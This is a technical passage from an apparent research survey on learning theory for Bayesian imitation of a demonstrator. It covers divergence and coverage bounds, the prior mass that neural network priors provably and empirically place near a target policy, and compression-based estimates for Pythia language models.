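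The length still matters because chi-squared divergence compounds from step to step, as in the earlier examples. The Bayes mixture needs only KL closeness, which is easier to achieve. But its bound holds on average over training records, while Foster and colleagues' guarantee holds for one chosen policy on all but a fraction $\delta$ of records.

### Coverage instead of KL divergence

Some uses of an imitator need much less than a close match. If a checker can recognize a good answer, the imitator can make $M$ attempts and submit the best one. It then only has to give the demonstrator's rollouts enough probability for one of them to turn up. The coverage profile from *The Coverage Principle*, applied here to whole rollouts with a threshold of $M$, measures this, and the divergence limits it:

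$$\mathrm{Cov}_M = \Pr\left[\frac{P^d}{P^{\text{imitator}}} \ge M\right] \;\le\; \frac{D}{\ln M - 1} \qquad (M > e).$$

With a divergence of 1 nat, at most 17% of the demonstrator's rollouts are more than 1,000 times less likely under the imitator than under the demonstrator. With a divergence of 20 nats, the inequality guarantees that this share is at most 10% only if the factor $M$ is at least about $10^{87}$.

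Actual coverage can be far better than this. The paper studies a simple one-parameter class of models. It proves that for any learner that outputs a single policy from the class, there is a demonstrator for which the divergence over a rollout is at least $H/(4N)$ with probability at least 1/4. The coverage bound for models with few parameters, however, grows only logarithmically with $H$. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence grew in proportion to the length while coverage didn't change. In some training runs, the divergence also kept improving while coverage got worse.

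Averaging removes most of the growth in KL divergence too. For the same one-parameter class, a Bayes mixture with a uniform prior has an average divergence of at most $(1 + \ln 4NH)/N$. With 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, this is 0.016 nats, while the single-policy lower bound is 0.25 nats. The lower bound doesn't apply to the mixture because the mixture isn't in the class.

Good coverage alone guarantees little about an imitator that acts without a checker. Suppose an imitator does something the demonstrator would never do in 99% of its rollouts, and copies the demonstrator perfectly in the rest. It is then 100 times less likely than the demonstrator to produce any given demonstrator rollout, so $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}$ is zero, the best possible value. With 1,000 attempts and a reliable checker, this imitator would almost always produce a rollout as good as the demonstrator's. The KL divergence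 is 4.6 nats, and the corresponding event limit is 99%, exactly the rate at which the imitator would go wrong on its own.

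## How much mass do neural network priors provably put near a target policy?

Neural network priors provably put some mass near a wide range of policies, but the guaranteed amount is usually tiny. For a network with a billion weights, the simplest argument shows that $-\ln w(B_\varepsilon)$, the negative log of the prior mass near the target policy, is at most about 4.8 billion nats. The guaranteed mass is much larger if the target policy depends smoothly on a few variables, or if a much smaller network could compute it. Nobody has proved that a human's policy meets either condition.

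### From weights to policies

A network with weights $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K)$ computes a policy $\pi_\theta$. The rule that takes $\theta$ to $\pi_\theta$ is the parameter-function map. To sample from a neural prior, draw each weight independently from a fixed distribution, such as a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and apply the map. The prior mass of a set $A$ of policies is the probability of drawing weights that compute a policy in $A$:

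$$w(A) = \Pr_\theta\left[\pi_\theta \in A\right].$$

The KL neighborhood therefore corresponds to a region of weight space,

$$\Theta_\varepsilon = \{\theta : D_n(\pi_\theta) \le n\varepsilon\},$$

and its prior mass is the Gaussian probability of that region.

Many settings of the parameters $\theta$ can give the same policy $\pi_\theta$. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes $\theta$ but not $\pi_\theta$. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel et al., 2024) shows that some functions have more such settings than others, so a uniform prior over weights is not uniform over functions. It favors functions that need few of the weights.

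### Counting parameters

The simplest lower bound on the mass starts from one good weight vector $\theta^*$, whose policy diverges from the demonstrator by $\varepsilon_0$ nats per step. Suppose that moving every weight by at most $r$ changes each action's score by at most $s$. After the softmax, the log probability of any action changes by at most $2s$. Every policy in this box around $\theta^*$ is then within $\varepsilon_0 + 2s$ of the demonstrator. (If $\theta^*$ matches the demonstrator exactly, the box's policies are within $s^2/2$, which is much smaller for small $s$.)

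The weights are independent, so the mass of the box is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. When $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, this gives

$$-\ln w(B_{\varepsilon_0 + 2s}) \;\lesssim\; K \ln\left(\frac{\sigma}{r}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\right) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{(\theta_i^*)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\pi$ is again the number.

The first term accounts for the required accuracy, and the second for each weight's distance from zero. A weight near zero that must be accurate to within a hundredth of a standard deviation contributes $\ln 125 = 4.8$ nats, so a billion such weights contribute 4.8 billion nats. Requiring ten times the accuracy adds 2.3 nats per weight. A weight one standard deviation from zero contributes an extra half nat.

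Averaged over the words a person speaks in a lifetime, 4.8 billion nats is about 10.3 nats per word, barely better than the 10.8 nats per word from guessing uniformly among 50,000 words. Averaged over $10^{12}$ words, it is only 0.005 nats per word.

Counting the reordered copies of the box barely improves the bound. A layer of 1,000 neurons has $1000!$ orderings, which lowers the negative log prior mass by at most $\ln 1000! \approx 5{,}900$ nats. If the layer before it is equally wide, the million weights between the two layers contribute 4.8 million nats.

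Proving how accurate the weights must be is harder. *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) tracks the error through a ReLU network, whose neurons output $\max(0, x)$. Each layer adds an error equal to the change in its own weights times the size of its input, and passes on the previous layer's error multiplied by up to the norm of its weight matrix. The errors can therefore multiply from layer to layer.

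Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, use a worst-case limit of this kind for weights between $-1$ and 1. To keep the output within $\tau$, it suffices that every weight is accurate to within

$$r = \frac{\tau}{(L+1)\,V},$$

where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $V$ is the product, over all layers, of the number of neurons plus one. With 1,000 inputs, ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, one output and $\tau = 0.01$, this requires an accuracy of about $5 \times 10^{-37}$. Under a uniform prior on $[-1, 1]$, each weight then costs about 84 nats instead of 4.8. The limit assumes that every error adds up in the same direction, which is probably far too pessimistic for a trained network. The figure of a hundredth of a standard deviation, on the other hand, is an assumption rather than a theorem.

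### Contraction rates for smooth targets

Papers on Bayesian neural networks usually report a contraction rate, which is how fast the posterior concentrates around the target as data accumulate. The regret bound requires only the prior-mass condition described earlier, which these papers verify in their proofs.

The target in these papers is usually an unknown function of $d$ numbers, and the learner observes its values with Gaussian noise. The function has smoothness $\beta$, which is roughly the number of bounded derivatives it has. With a noise variance of 1, the KL divergence is half the squared error, so a contraction rate of $\rho_n$ corresponds to a KL radius of order $\rho_n^2$. The prior-mass condition then limits the negative log of the prior mass within that radius to a constant times $n\rho_n^2$.

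Polson and Ročková proved a near-optimal rate for deep ReLU networks, going beyond an earlier result by Lee that showed convergence for a single hidden layer but not its speed. Their rate is $\rho_n = n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ times a power of $\log n$. Leaving out the logarithms and constants, the prior cost is

$$n\rho_n^2 = n^{d/(2\beta+d)}.$$

This has the same form as the earlier case where the mass shrinks exponentially, with $\mu = d/(2\beta)$. The table uses $\beta = 2$ and a million observations.

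| Input dimension $d$ | Prior cost | Cost per observation | Increase in $n$ that halves the cost per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 nats | 0.000016 | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 19,000 nats | 0.019 | 11 times |
| 100 | 590,000 nats | 0.59 | 67 million times |
| 1,000 | 950,000 nats | 0.95 | $4 \times 10^{75}$ times |

The exponent comes from counting parameters in a network whose size depends on $n$. *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (Kong and Kim, 2024) uses layers with about $n^{d/(2(2\beta+d))}$ neurons. For $d = 10$, $\beta = 2$ and a million observations, that is about 139 neurons per layer and 19,000 weights between neighboring layers. The best network of this size has a squared error of about 0.019, which also comes to about 19,000 when summed over the million observations. A wider network would fit better, but the prior would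 put less mass near it.

The omitted factors are large. Kong and Kim's rate includes $(\log n)^\gamma$ with $\gamma > 2$, and squaring this multiplies the 19,000 nats by more than 36,000. The bound is then about 700 nats per observation, whereas guessing a yes-or-no answer with even odds gives a loss of only 0.69 nats. Even with all other constants set to 1, the bound wouldn't fall below 0.69 until about $10^{25}$ observations. These theorems show how the bound grows, but they don't give a usable number for a real network.

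### Gaussian and heavy-tailed weights

Polson and Ročková's spike-and-slab prior sets most weights to exactly zero and draws the rest uniformly from $[-1, 1]$. Drawing every weight from a Gaussian is more common but was harder to analyze. *Risk bounds for aggregated shallow neural networks using Gaussian prior* (2021) obtained the same exponent for one hidden layer, with the width and the prior's variances chosen to suit the target.

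For deep networks without zeroed weights, earlier proofs that an accurate network exists needed weights that grow without limit as the error shrinks. A Gaussian prior puts very little mass near such weights, since its log density 100 standard deviations from zero is about 5,000 nats lower than at zero. Kong and Kim construct networks that are just as accurate but keep every weight below a fixed size, so their theorem covers Gaussian priors and most others in common use. It also covers yes-or-no choices, such as whether a driver brakes, where the KL divergence is at most an eighth of the squared error in the log-odds. However, the designer would have to know the target's smoothness beforehand to choose the right width.

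Castillo and Egels (2024) use heavy-tailed weights to reach a near-optimal rate without knowing the smoothness. In *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, they fix a network that is wider than necessary and draw every weight from a distribution such as the Cauchy, shrunk to a tiny scale. Most of their results are for tempered posteriors.

To see why the tails matter, suppose a good network has a billion weights, of which a million equal 0.5 and the rest are zero, and each must be accurate to within 0.01.

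| Prior on each weight | Cost of a weight at zero | Cost of a weight at 0.5 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 4.8 nats | 5.0 nats | 4.8 billion nats |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.016 | 0.76 | 473 | 1.2 billion |
| Spike-and-slab with a million nonzero weights | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 million |
| Cauchy, scale $10^{-6}$ | 0.00006 | 17.5 | 17.5 million |

A standard deviation of 0.016 is about the best for a single Gaussian here. A smaller one would put more mass near the target's zero weights but far less near the others. The Cauchy density falls only like $1/x^2$, so it can put nearly all its mass near zero and still leave enough at 0.5. The spike-and-slab prior puts even more mass near the target, even though 7.9 of its 12.5 nats per nonzero weight go to specifying which weights are nonzero. But it is hard to compute with, because the learner has to search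 over patterns of zeros.

In *Leveraging tails for adaptation*, Agapiou, Castillo and Egels (2026) study priors between these extremes, with densities proportional to $e^{-|x|^p/p}$. The Gaussian has $p = 2$, and smaller $p$ gives heavier tails. For networks with one hidden layer, one input and far more neurons than necessary, they prove rates that improve as $p$ falls. With $p = 2/\ln n$, the rate is within a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$ of the best possible for any smoothness up to 2.

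Their simulations are consistent with this. With 4,000 observations and a scale that didn't depend on the target's smoothness, the average error was 0.90 for Gaussian weights and 0.05 for $p = 1/4$. Choosing the scale to suit the target lowered these errors to 0.21 and 0.04.

Depth might give Gaussian networks a similar advantage. Earlier research found that the outputs of a random Gaussian network with $L$ layers have tails like those of a prior with $p = 2/L$, so 14 layers would roughly match the recommended $p$ for a million observations. Agapiou and colleagues present this only as an informal analogy, because it leaves out the dependence between a layer's outputs. They know of no contraction theorem for deep Gaussian networks that are larger than the data require, which is the case closest to common practice.

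### Composition and low-dimensional inputs

Neural network priors can provably put more mass near a target with many inputs if the target is built from simple parts. A driver's decision to brake may depend on 1,000 sensor readings, but only through estimates, such as the distance to the car ahead, that each use ten readings or fewer. Kong and Kim prove that the rate then depends on the hardest part instead of the total number of inputs. If every part has smoothness 2 and at most ten inputs, the bound on the negative log prior mass near the target for a million observations falls from 950,000 nats to 19,000, again ignoring constants.

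Castillo and Egels get the same benefit from a prior that doesn't specify the structure. In their analysis, a rough part can make an earlier, smoother part count as less smooth. If a part with smoothness 2 feeds into one with smoothness 1/2, the first counts as having smoothness $2 \times 1/2 = 1$. If that first part has ten inputs, the nats it requires rise from 19,000 to 100,000.

The inputs may also vary in only a few ways. A camera image has millions of pixels, but the images from a car on a familiar road may depend mainly on its position and the lighting. Castillo and Egels measure this with the Minkowski dimension. The dimension is $t$ if halving the side of a small cube multiplies the number of cubes needed to cover the inputs by about $2^t$. Their rate depends on $t$ instead of $d$, up to an arbitrarily small increase.

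A different kind of target makes the dimension almost irrelevant. McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, describe a prior on networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron's input weights are multiples of $1/M$, and their absolute values sum to at most 1. A neuron has at most $(2d+1)^M$ settings, because each of its $M$ units of weight can go to any of $d$ inputs, with either sign, or remain unused. If all settings are equally likely, a particular network of $m$ neurons costs at most

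$$m\,M \ln(2d+1).$$

With $m = M = 20$, that is about 3,000 nats for 1,000 inputs and about 5,800 nats for a million. These networks can approximate any average of such neurons, including averages of infinitely many, but this is a small class of functions when $d$ is large.

### Small teachers inside large students

Prior mass can also be high because a large network contains many copies of a small one. Buzaglo and colleagues call the small network the teacher and the large one the student. Each weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, and all values are equally likely. A student computes exactly the teacher's function if some of its neurons copy the teacher's and the others have no effect on the output.

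In an ordinary network, the extra neurons have no effect if their connections to the copied neurons are all zero. Write $d_l$ for the student's width at layer $l$ and $d_l^*$ for the teacher's. The cost is then at most

$$\ln Q \sum_l \big(d_l^*\, d_{l-1} + d_l^*\big).$$

The weights into the extra neurons can take any value, so they cost nothing. The cost falls further if each neuron has its own scaling factor, as in networks with batch normalization. Setting an extra neuron's scaling factor and bias to zero switches it off, and the cost is at most

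$$\ln Q \sum_l \big(d_l^*\, d_{l-1}^* + 2 d_l\big).$$

For example, a student could have 1,000 inputs, ten hidden layers of 10,000 neurons each, and one output, with a teacher whose hidden layers have 100 neurons each. Each weight has 8 bits, so $Q = 256$.

| What the prior must match | Cost, at most |
|---|---|
| Every weight of the student | 5.05 billion nats |
| The teacher's function, in an ordinary student | 50.5 million |
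| The teacher's function, in a student with scaling factors | 2.2 million |
| Every weight of the teacher, with scaling factors | 1.1 million |

The student has about 910 million weights, but with scaling factors it costs only about twice as much as the teacher alone.

Buzaglo and colleagues use these costs to show that a random student that fits all its training labels usually predicts new ones well too. Their networks output a yes or no, but the same count works if the output is a probability. If the teacher diverges from a demonstrator by $\varepsilon_0$ nats per step, the neighborhood bound for the student with scaling factors is

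$$R_n \;\le\; n\varepsilon_0 + 2.2 \text{ million}.$$

*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) extends the analysis to labels with random errors, for student networks with at least 16 layers of binary-output neurons.

With continuous weights, an exact match has probability zero, so the extra neurons must be harmless over a whole region of weight space. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a version for one hidden layer that requires every data point to be some distance from the boundaries where the teacher's neurons switch. With Gaussian data, this distance was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than before.

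ReLU networks offer another way. Once a neuron's total input is negative, its output is exactly zero, and small changes to its weights don't matter. Nagayasu and Watanabe use this to prove that

$$R_n \;\le\; \lambda \ln n + C,$$

where $\lambda$ is half the teacher's number of parameters if the inputs are bounded or nonnegative. Otherwise $\lambda$ also grows with the width of the student's first hidden layer. For the teacher above, without scaling factors, $\lambda \ln n$ is about 2.0 million nats after a billion observations.

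The constant $C$ doesn't grow with $n$, but it can be much larger than that. One way to switch off an extra neuron is to make its bias and its weights from the copied neurons negative. Under a symmetric prior, each sign requirement halves the prior mass, adding 0.69 nats. In the example, with nonnegative inputs, the signs alone add about 13 million nats. Nagayasu and Watanabe also assume that the teacher matches the target exactly.

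No one knows how large such a teacher would have to be for most real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues noted in 2024 that no network had reached zero test error on real data, even on simple images of handwritten digits. They calculated that their bound would be meaningful for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, if a teacher with about 159,000 parameters could label the images correctly. They couldn't check whether such a teacher exists, because small networks are hard to train even when good weights exist.

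### Where human text may not fit

The theorems on smooth targets assume independent inputs, but a person's successive histories depend on one another. This dependence matters for posterior concentration but not for the regret bound, which relies on the prior mass near the target. Kong and Kim's approximation limits the error at every possible input, so that mass is the same however the inputs arise.

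The dimension of the input is a more serious problem. If each word in a 1,000-word history becomes 100 numbers, then $d = 100{,}000$. With $\beta = 2$ and $10^{12}$ observations, the formula gives 0.999 nats per observation, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorems could give a much better bound if a person's next word depended on the history through a few simple summaries, or if real histories varied in only a few ways. Both seem plausible to some extent, but neither has been proved.

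The smoothness assumption is also doubtful for text. Adding the word "not" to a long request can reverse the answer. A smooth function can still pass through any finite set of separate points, so text doesn't strictly violate the assumption. But the function may need very steep slopes, and the constants in the theorems depend on that steepness.

Kong and Kim's result for yes-or-no choices also assumes bounded log-odds, meaning that no answer is almost certain. Text violates this assumption, because a person would never use most of a 50,000-word vocabulary at a given point in a sentence. Smoothing can keep the divergence finite, but it has the drawback described earlier. The number of possible words is less of an obstacle, since 16 yes-or-no choices can identify any one of 50,000 words, and the divergences of those choices add by the chain rule.

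Finally, most of these proofs are for fully connected networks, but language models have a different design. Buzaglo and colleagues extend their proof to convolutional networks. They expect similar results for attention layers, a main component of language models, if the student has spare attention heads and no layer normalization, but most language models use some form of normalization.

Approximating a person with a small teacher network seems the most promising way to get a useful bound. The earlier goal of 0.1 nats per word over a lifetime of speech leaves about 46 million nats for the negative log of the prior mass near the target policy. At 5.5 nats per 8-bit weight, that is enough for a teacher with about 8 million weights, or slightly fewer once the student's extra neurons are included. The teacher would have to stay within 0.001 nats per word of the person, and no theorem establishes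 how large a network that requires.

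## How much prior mass surrounds a trained network, as measured?

In trained language models, the measured values of $-\ln w(B_\varepsilon)$, the negative log of the neighborhood's prior mass, range from under 1 to about 27 nats per weight. The low values are for priors built from a compression scheme, and the high value is for a neural prior, which draws the weights at random. The high value is probably well above the true one. Each neighborhood surrounds the trained network, so its prior mass is near the demonstrator only if the network is.

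### The volume of weight space around a network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the chance that random initialization would produce a network that behaves like a given trained one. They measure how far a network's policy diverges from the trained network's, averaged over held-out inputs, and look for weights that keep this divergence below a cutoff. They include weights in the measured region only if the divergence stays below the cutoff along the whole straight line from the trained weights.

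One of their networks is Pythia 31M, the second-smallest in a family of open language models. With a cutoff of 0.01 nats, they estimate

$$w \approx 10^{-3.6 \times 10^8}, \qquad -\ln w \approx 829 \text{ million nats}.$$

The model has about 31 million weights, so this is about 27 nats per weight.

The method behind this figure picks random directions in weight space and finds the distance $r$ along each one at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. In $N$ dimensions, the region's volume is proportional to the average of $r^N$ over all directions. (For a Gaussian prior, the prior density is integrated along each line instead.) Because $N$ is large, this average depends almost entirely on the few directions in which the region extends farthest, and random sampling rarely finds them. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit along half of its axes and 0.01 units along the rest.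 It has the volume of a ball of radius 0.1, but a typical random direction reaches the boundary at 0.014. The volume estimate is then too low by a factor of 7 per dimension, or about 2 nats per weight.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the imbalance. They find these directions using the running average of each weight's squared gradient that Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps. Their method raised the estimate for Pythia by more than extra sampling plausibly could have.

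The result is almost certainly a lower limit on the region's prior mass, and so an upper limit on $-\ln w(B_\varepsilon)$. The volume estimate is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a $10^{-100}$ chance of being $10^{100}$ times too high. Even that error would change $-\ln w(B_\varepsilon)$ by only 230 nats out of 829 million. Underestimates can be far larger, and other regions of weight space that give nearly the same policy would add more mass. But the divergence was measured on only 20 text sequences (10,926 tokens). Weights that change the model's behavior only on other text still count as near, so the limit strictly applies only to behavior on those sequences.

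The true figure is probably much lower than 27 nats per weight, since storing a weight as a 32-bit number takes only 22. By the previous section's formula, a weight near zero would contribute 27 nats only if it had to be accurate to about three trillionths of a standard deviation. Some of the 27 nats may come from weights that training moved far from zero, because a weight seven standard deviations out contributes 24.5 nats for its distance alone. The rest probably comes from volume the sampling missed. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the true values.

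They also varied the cutoff $\varepsilon$ and found that the estimated mass scales roughly like $\varepsilon^{N/2}$, as in a regular model. The method might produce this scaling even if the true mass shrinks more slowly, because the divergence grows with the square of the distance along almost any random line through the trained weights. This makes $r$ proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $r^N$ proportional to $\varepsilon^{N/2}$.

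The trend can still give an upper bound on regret. Suppose the demonstrator is Pythia 31M, and a Bayesian imitator with the same architecture observes $10^{12}$ tokens generated by the demonstrator. If the trend continues to small enough cutoffs, the best radius $\lambda/n$ is about 0.000016. The bound is then about 945 million nats, or less than 0.001 nats per token.

The prior mass around Pythia 31M fell throughout its training. A later checkpoint may be closer to the source of its training text, but it is harder to find. Overfitting can also lower the mass. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, and a second version that was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fit their training data, but the second generalized worse and ended with less prior mass around it.

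### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how fast the prior mass around a trained network shrinks as the allowed increase in loss shrinks. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the definition, which comes from Edmund Lau and colleagues. It is based on the weights that lie in a ball around the trained weights $\theta^*$ and have an average log loss less than $\varepsilon$ above that of $\theta^*$. For small $\varepsilon$, the prior mass of these weights shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, as in the volume law from earlier, and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

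Excess log loss is useful for the regret bound because, when the data come from the demonstrator, a policy's average log loss is its divergence from the demonstrator plus a constant. So if the trained network diverges from the demonstrator by $\varepsilon_0$ nats per step, every policy in this region is within $\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon$ of the demonstrator.

The coefficient can be far below half the number of weights, as the earlier two-weight example showed. Urdshals and colleagues express the difference in bits. Specifying two weights to a tolerance of $2^{-8}$ takes about 8 bits when both matter separately ($\lambda = 1$), but about 2 bits in a model whose low-loss region has a more complicated shape ($\lambda = 1/4$).

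However, $\lambda$ alone doesn't bound the prior mass from above or below, because the constant in front of $\varepsilon^\lambda$ can be anything. A region's prior mass can shrink slowly as $\varepsilon$ decreases and still be tiny at every $\varepsilon$.

To estimate $\lambda$, researchers let the weights wander randomly around $\theta^*$ and measure how much the loss rises. They sample weights with a probability density proportional to

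$$\exp\left(-n\beta L(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right),$$

where $L$ is the average log loss, $n\beta$ sets how strongly the loss confines the weights, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the weights are pulled back to $\theta^*$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)] - L(\theta^*)\big).$$

This works because the density of $K$ is proportional to $K^{\lambda-1}$ when the mass with excess loss below $K$ is proportional to $K^\lambda$. Weighting this density by $e^{-n\beta K}$ gives an average excess loss of $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying that average by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$.

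Urdshals and colleagues applied this method to Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Their estimates of $\lambda$ were in the hundreds, whereas half the number of weights in the largest model is 3.45 billion. With $\lambda = 500$ and 140 billion tokens, $\lambda \ln n$ is about 12,800 nats, or 2.3 kilobytes. That seems far too little to describe everything a language model has learned. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values for large networks among the method's problems.

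The pull toward $\theta^*$ may explain part of this. If the excess loss in some direction is $hx^2/2$ at distance $x$, that direction should add 1/2 to $\lambda$. With the pull, it adds only

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}.$$

Urdshals and colleagues used $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$, so a direction with $h = 0.1$ adds 0.005 to the estimate instead of 0.5. A network could have billions of such directions, and the estimate would omit nearly all of their contribution.

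The estimates may still be useful for comparing checkpoints of one model. Urdshals and colleagues rounded each model's weights to a grid and found the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 nats. Over a wide range of checkpoints, this number increased linearly with $\hat\lambda$, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98, though some correlation is expected because both quantities rise during training. The absolute values don't fit, because their formula for the bits needed per weight, taken literally, gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit for the largest model, while any real grid needs at least one bit.

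*From Global to Local* (2025) tests the sampling methods on deep linear networks with 100,000 to 100 million weights. These networks have no nonlinear steps, and their exact coefficients are known. Samplers that adapt the step size for each weight did better, though less clearly on the smallest networks. Other large networks usually have no exact value to compare with, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the standard sampler is not guaranteed to converge.

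Settings also vary widely. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports 49,588 estimates for attention heads, layers and whole models, scored only on closing brackets. For a whole model it uses $n\beta = 1.77$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, which makes the pull toward the starting weights much weaker relative to the loss. But each run has only 210 very small steps, enough for a weight to drift about 0.03 from its starting value, whereas the target distribution has a spread of about 3 in a flat direction. The reported averages also include the first 150 steps, which are meant to let the sampler settle. These estimates therefore probably reflect the curvature close to the trained weights more than the volume law.

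### Compression

A code for describing networks is also a prior over them. If no codeword is the beginning of another, the sum of $2^{-K}$ over all codewords is at most 1, where $K$ is a codeword's length in bits. A network with a $K$-bit description can therefore have a prior weight of $2^{-K}$. If that network is in the neighborhood, then

$$-\ln w(B_\varepsilon) \le K \ln 2 \approx 0.69\,K.$$

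The length of a compressed network's codeword gives a lower limit on the mass of its neighborhood under the code's own prior. Random initialization could give the same neighborhood much less mass. The two-part code of Urdshals and colleagues avoids this gap by basing each codeword's length on the share of weight space around the candidate it describes, which practical compression schemes don't do.

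Researchers have mostly used short descriptions of networks to prove that the networks will predict new data about as well as their training data. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first guarantees that language models, including some with over 800 million weights, would predict new data better than random guessing. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports that the compression was so severe that these models wrote ungrammatical text. It extends the guarantees to models with up to 70 billion weights by treating each token, instead of each document, as a data point. Extreme compression reduces the neighborhood bound's penalty for finding a network but increases its penalty for mismatch.

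Milder compression keeps the network's behavior largely intact. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, rounded the weights of Pythia models to 4 bits each, or 2.8 nats. For Pythia 31M, that would be 86 million nats, about a tenth of the estimate for random initialization. They studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, so 2.8 nats per weight is about 0.14 nats per training token.

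Finzi and colleagues also work through a typical case with 3 bits per weight, in which rounding adds about 0.1 nats per token to the loss. A Bayes mixture over all 3-bit networks would lose at most 0.10 nats per token more than the rounded network on the same data, and so at most about 0.2 more than the unrounded network. Their guarantee for the rounded network is much looser, at about 1.8 nats per token above the unrounded network's training loss. It covers the loss on newly drawn tokens for one network chosen after training, and its largest term is the description length per token multiplied by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, a factor of about 11.

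Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, get shorter descriptions by encoding how a network learned instead of its final weights. A teacher network trains on real text, and a student network learns only from text that it generates itself. At each step:

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches from an agreed random seed.
2. The teacher picks one, using a rule that makes the chosen batch a random sample from the teacher's own distribution.
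3. The code records the number of the chosen batch, and the student trains on it.

Anyone with the code, the seed and the student's starting weights can repeat the training and get the same student, without the teacher. If the teacher's distribution over batches diverges from the student's by $D$ bits, the step costs on average at most

$$D + 2\log_2(1 + D) + 5.21 \text{ bits}.$$

The code length depends on how much the teacher and student disagree, not on how unpredictable the text is or how many weights the student has.

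For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the total code length is close to 1 bit (0.69 nats) per weight, or about 0.035 nats per token. The rate falls as models grow. At a fixed loss, larger models had shorter total codes despite having more weights. Text required a longer code than images, and random strings required a very short one because a model can learn almost nothing from them.

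No one has sent a large language model this way, because finding the right batch would take far too long. At 0.05 bits per token, a batch of 524,288 tokens takes about 26,000 bits to encode, so the search would involve roughly $2^{26{,}000}$ candidates. Qiu and colleagues instead calculate the code's length, which requires only about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. The existence of a short code is enough to establish the prior weight, even if nobody can write the code down, but the code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher.

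### Excess loss during training

A network's training record shows how much log loss it accumulated while learning. Let $\pi_t$ be the network just before it trains on token $a_t$, and $\hat\pi$ the final network. The summed excess loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln\frac{\hat\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\pi_t(a_t \mid h_{<t})}.$$

On a graph of loss against tokens seen, this is the area between the training curve and the final loss. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the network predicts each piece of data before training on it, so the training curve effectively shows test loss.

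The same sum appears in prequential coding, which compresses data by predicting each item with a model trained on the earlier ones. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) shows how to compute the code's length from training logs. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) instead trains a new network on each of a series of increasingly large datasets.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) interprets part of a prequential code's length as information in the weights. In the terms used here, that part, the summed excess loss, is a regret measured against the final network rather than a measure of prior mass. Qiu and colleagues also point out that it doesn't provide a way to reconstruct the network, so the argument that turns a description into a prior weight doesn't apply.

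The measured values are large. Finzi and colleagues fit the sum across the Pythia models, in bits, by

$$6 \times 10^5\,\sqrt{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights. For a billion weights this is $1.9 \times 10^{10}$ bits, which is 13 nats per weight or 0.66 nats per token. It grows more slowly than the number of weights, so it would fall below 4 bits per weight for models with more than about 20 billion.

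They also derive the growth from a scaling law, an empirical formula in which the loss after $k$ tokens is a constant plus $B/k^\beta$, for a model of fixed size. Summing the excess over $n$ tokens gives approximately

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{B}{k^\beta} - \frac{B}{n^\beta}\right) \approx \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,B\,n^{1-\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.37$, the sum grows like $n^{0.63}$, much faster than the volume law's $\lambda \ln n$. If training behaved like a Bayes mixture, this growth would fit the earlier case where prior mass shrinks exponentially, with $-\ln w(B_\varepsilon)$ growing like $\varepsilon^{-1.7}$.

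For an exact Bayes mixture, the measured sum would give an upper bound on the prior mass. The mixture's total loss can exceed the final network's by at most $n\varepsilon - \ln w(A)$ on average, where $A$ contains the policies whose average log loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the final network's, so a large excess would prove that $A$ has little prior mass. But networks train by gradient descent, which may learn more slowly than the mixture, so a network's excess loss gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the prior mass.

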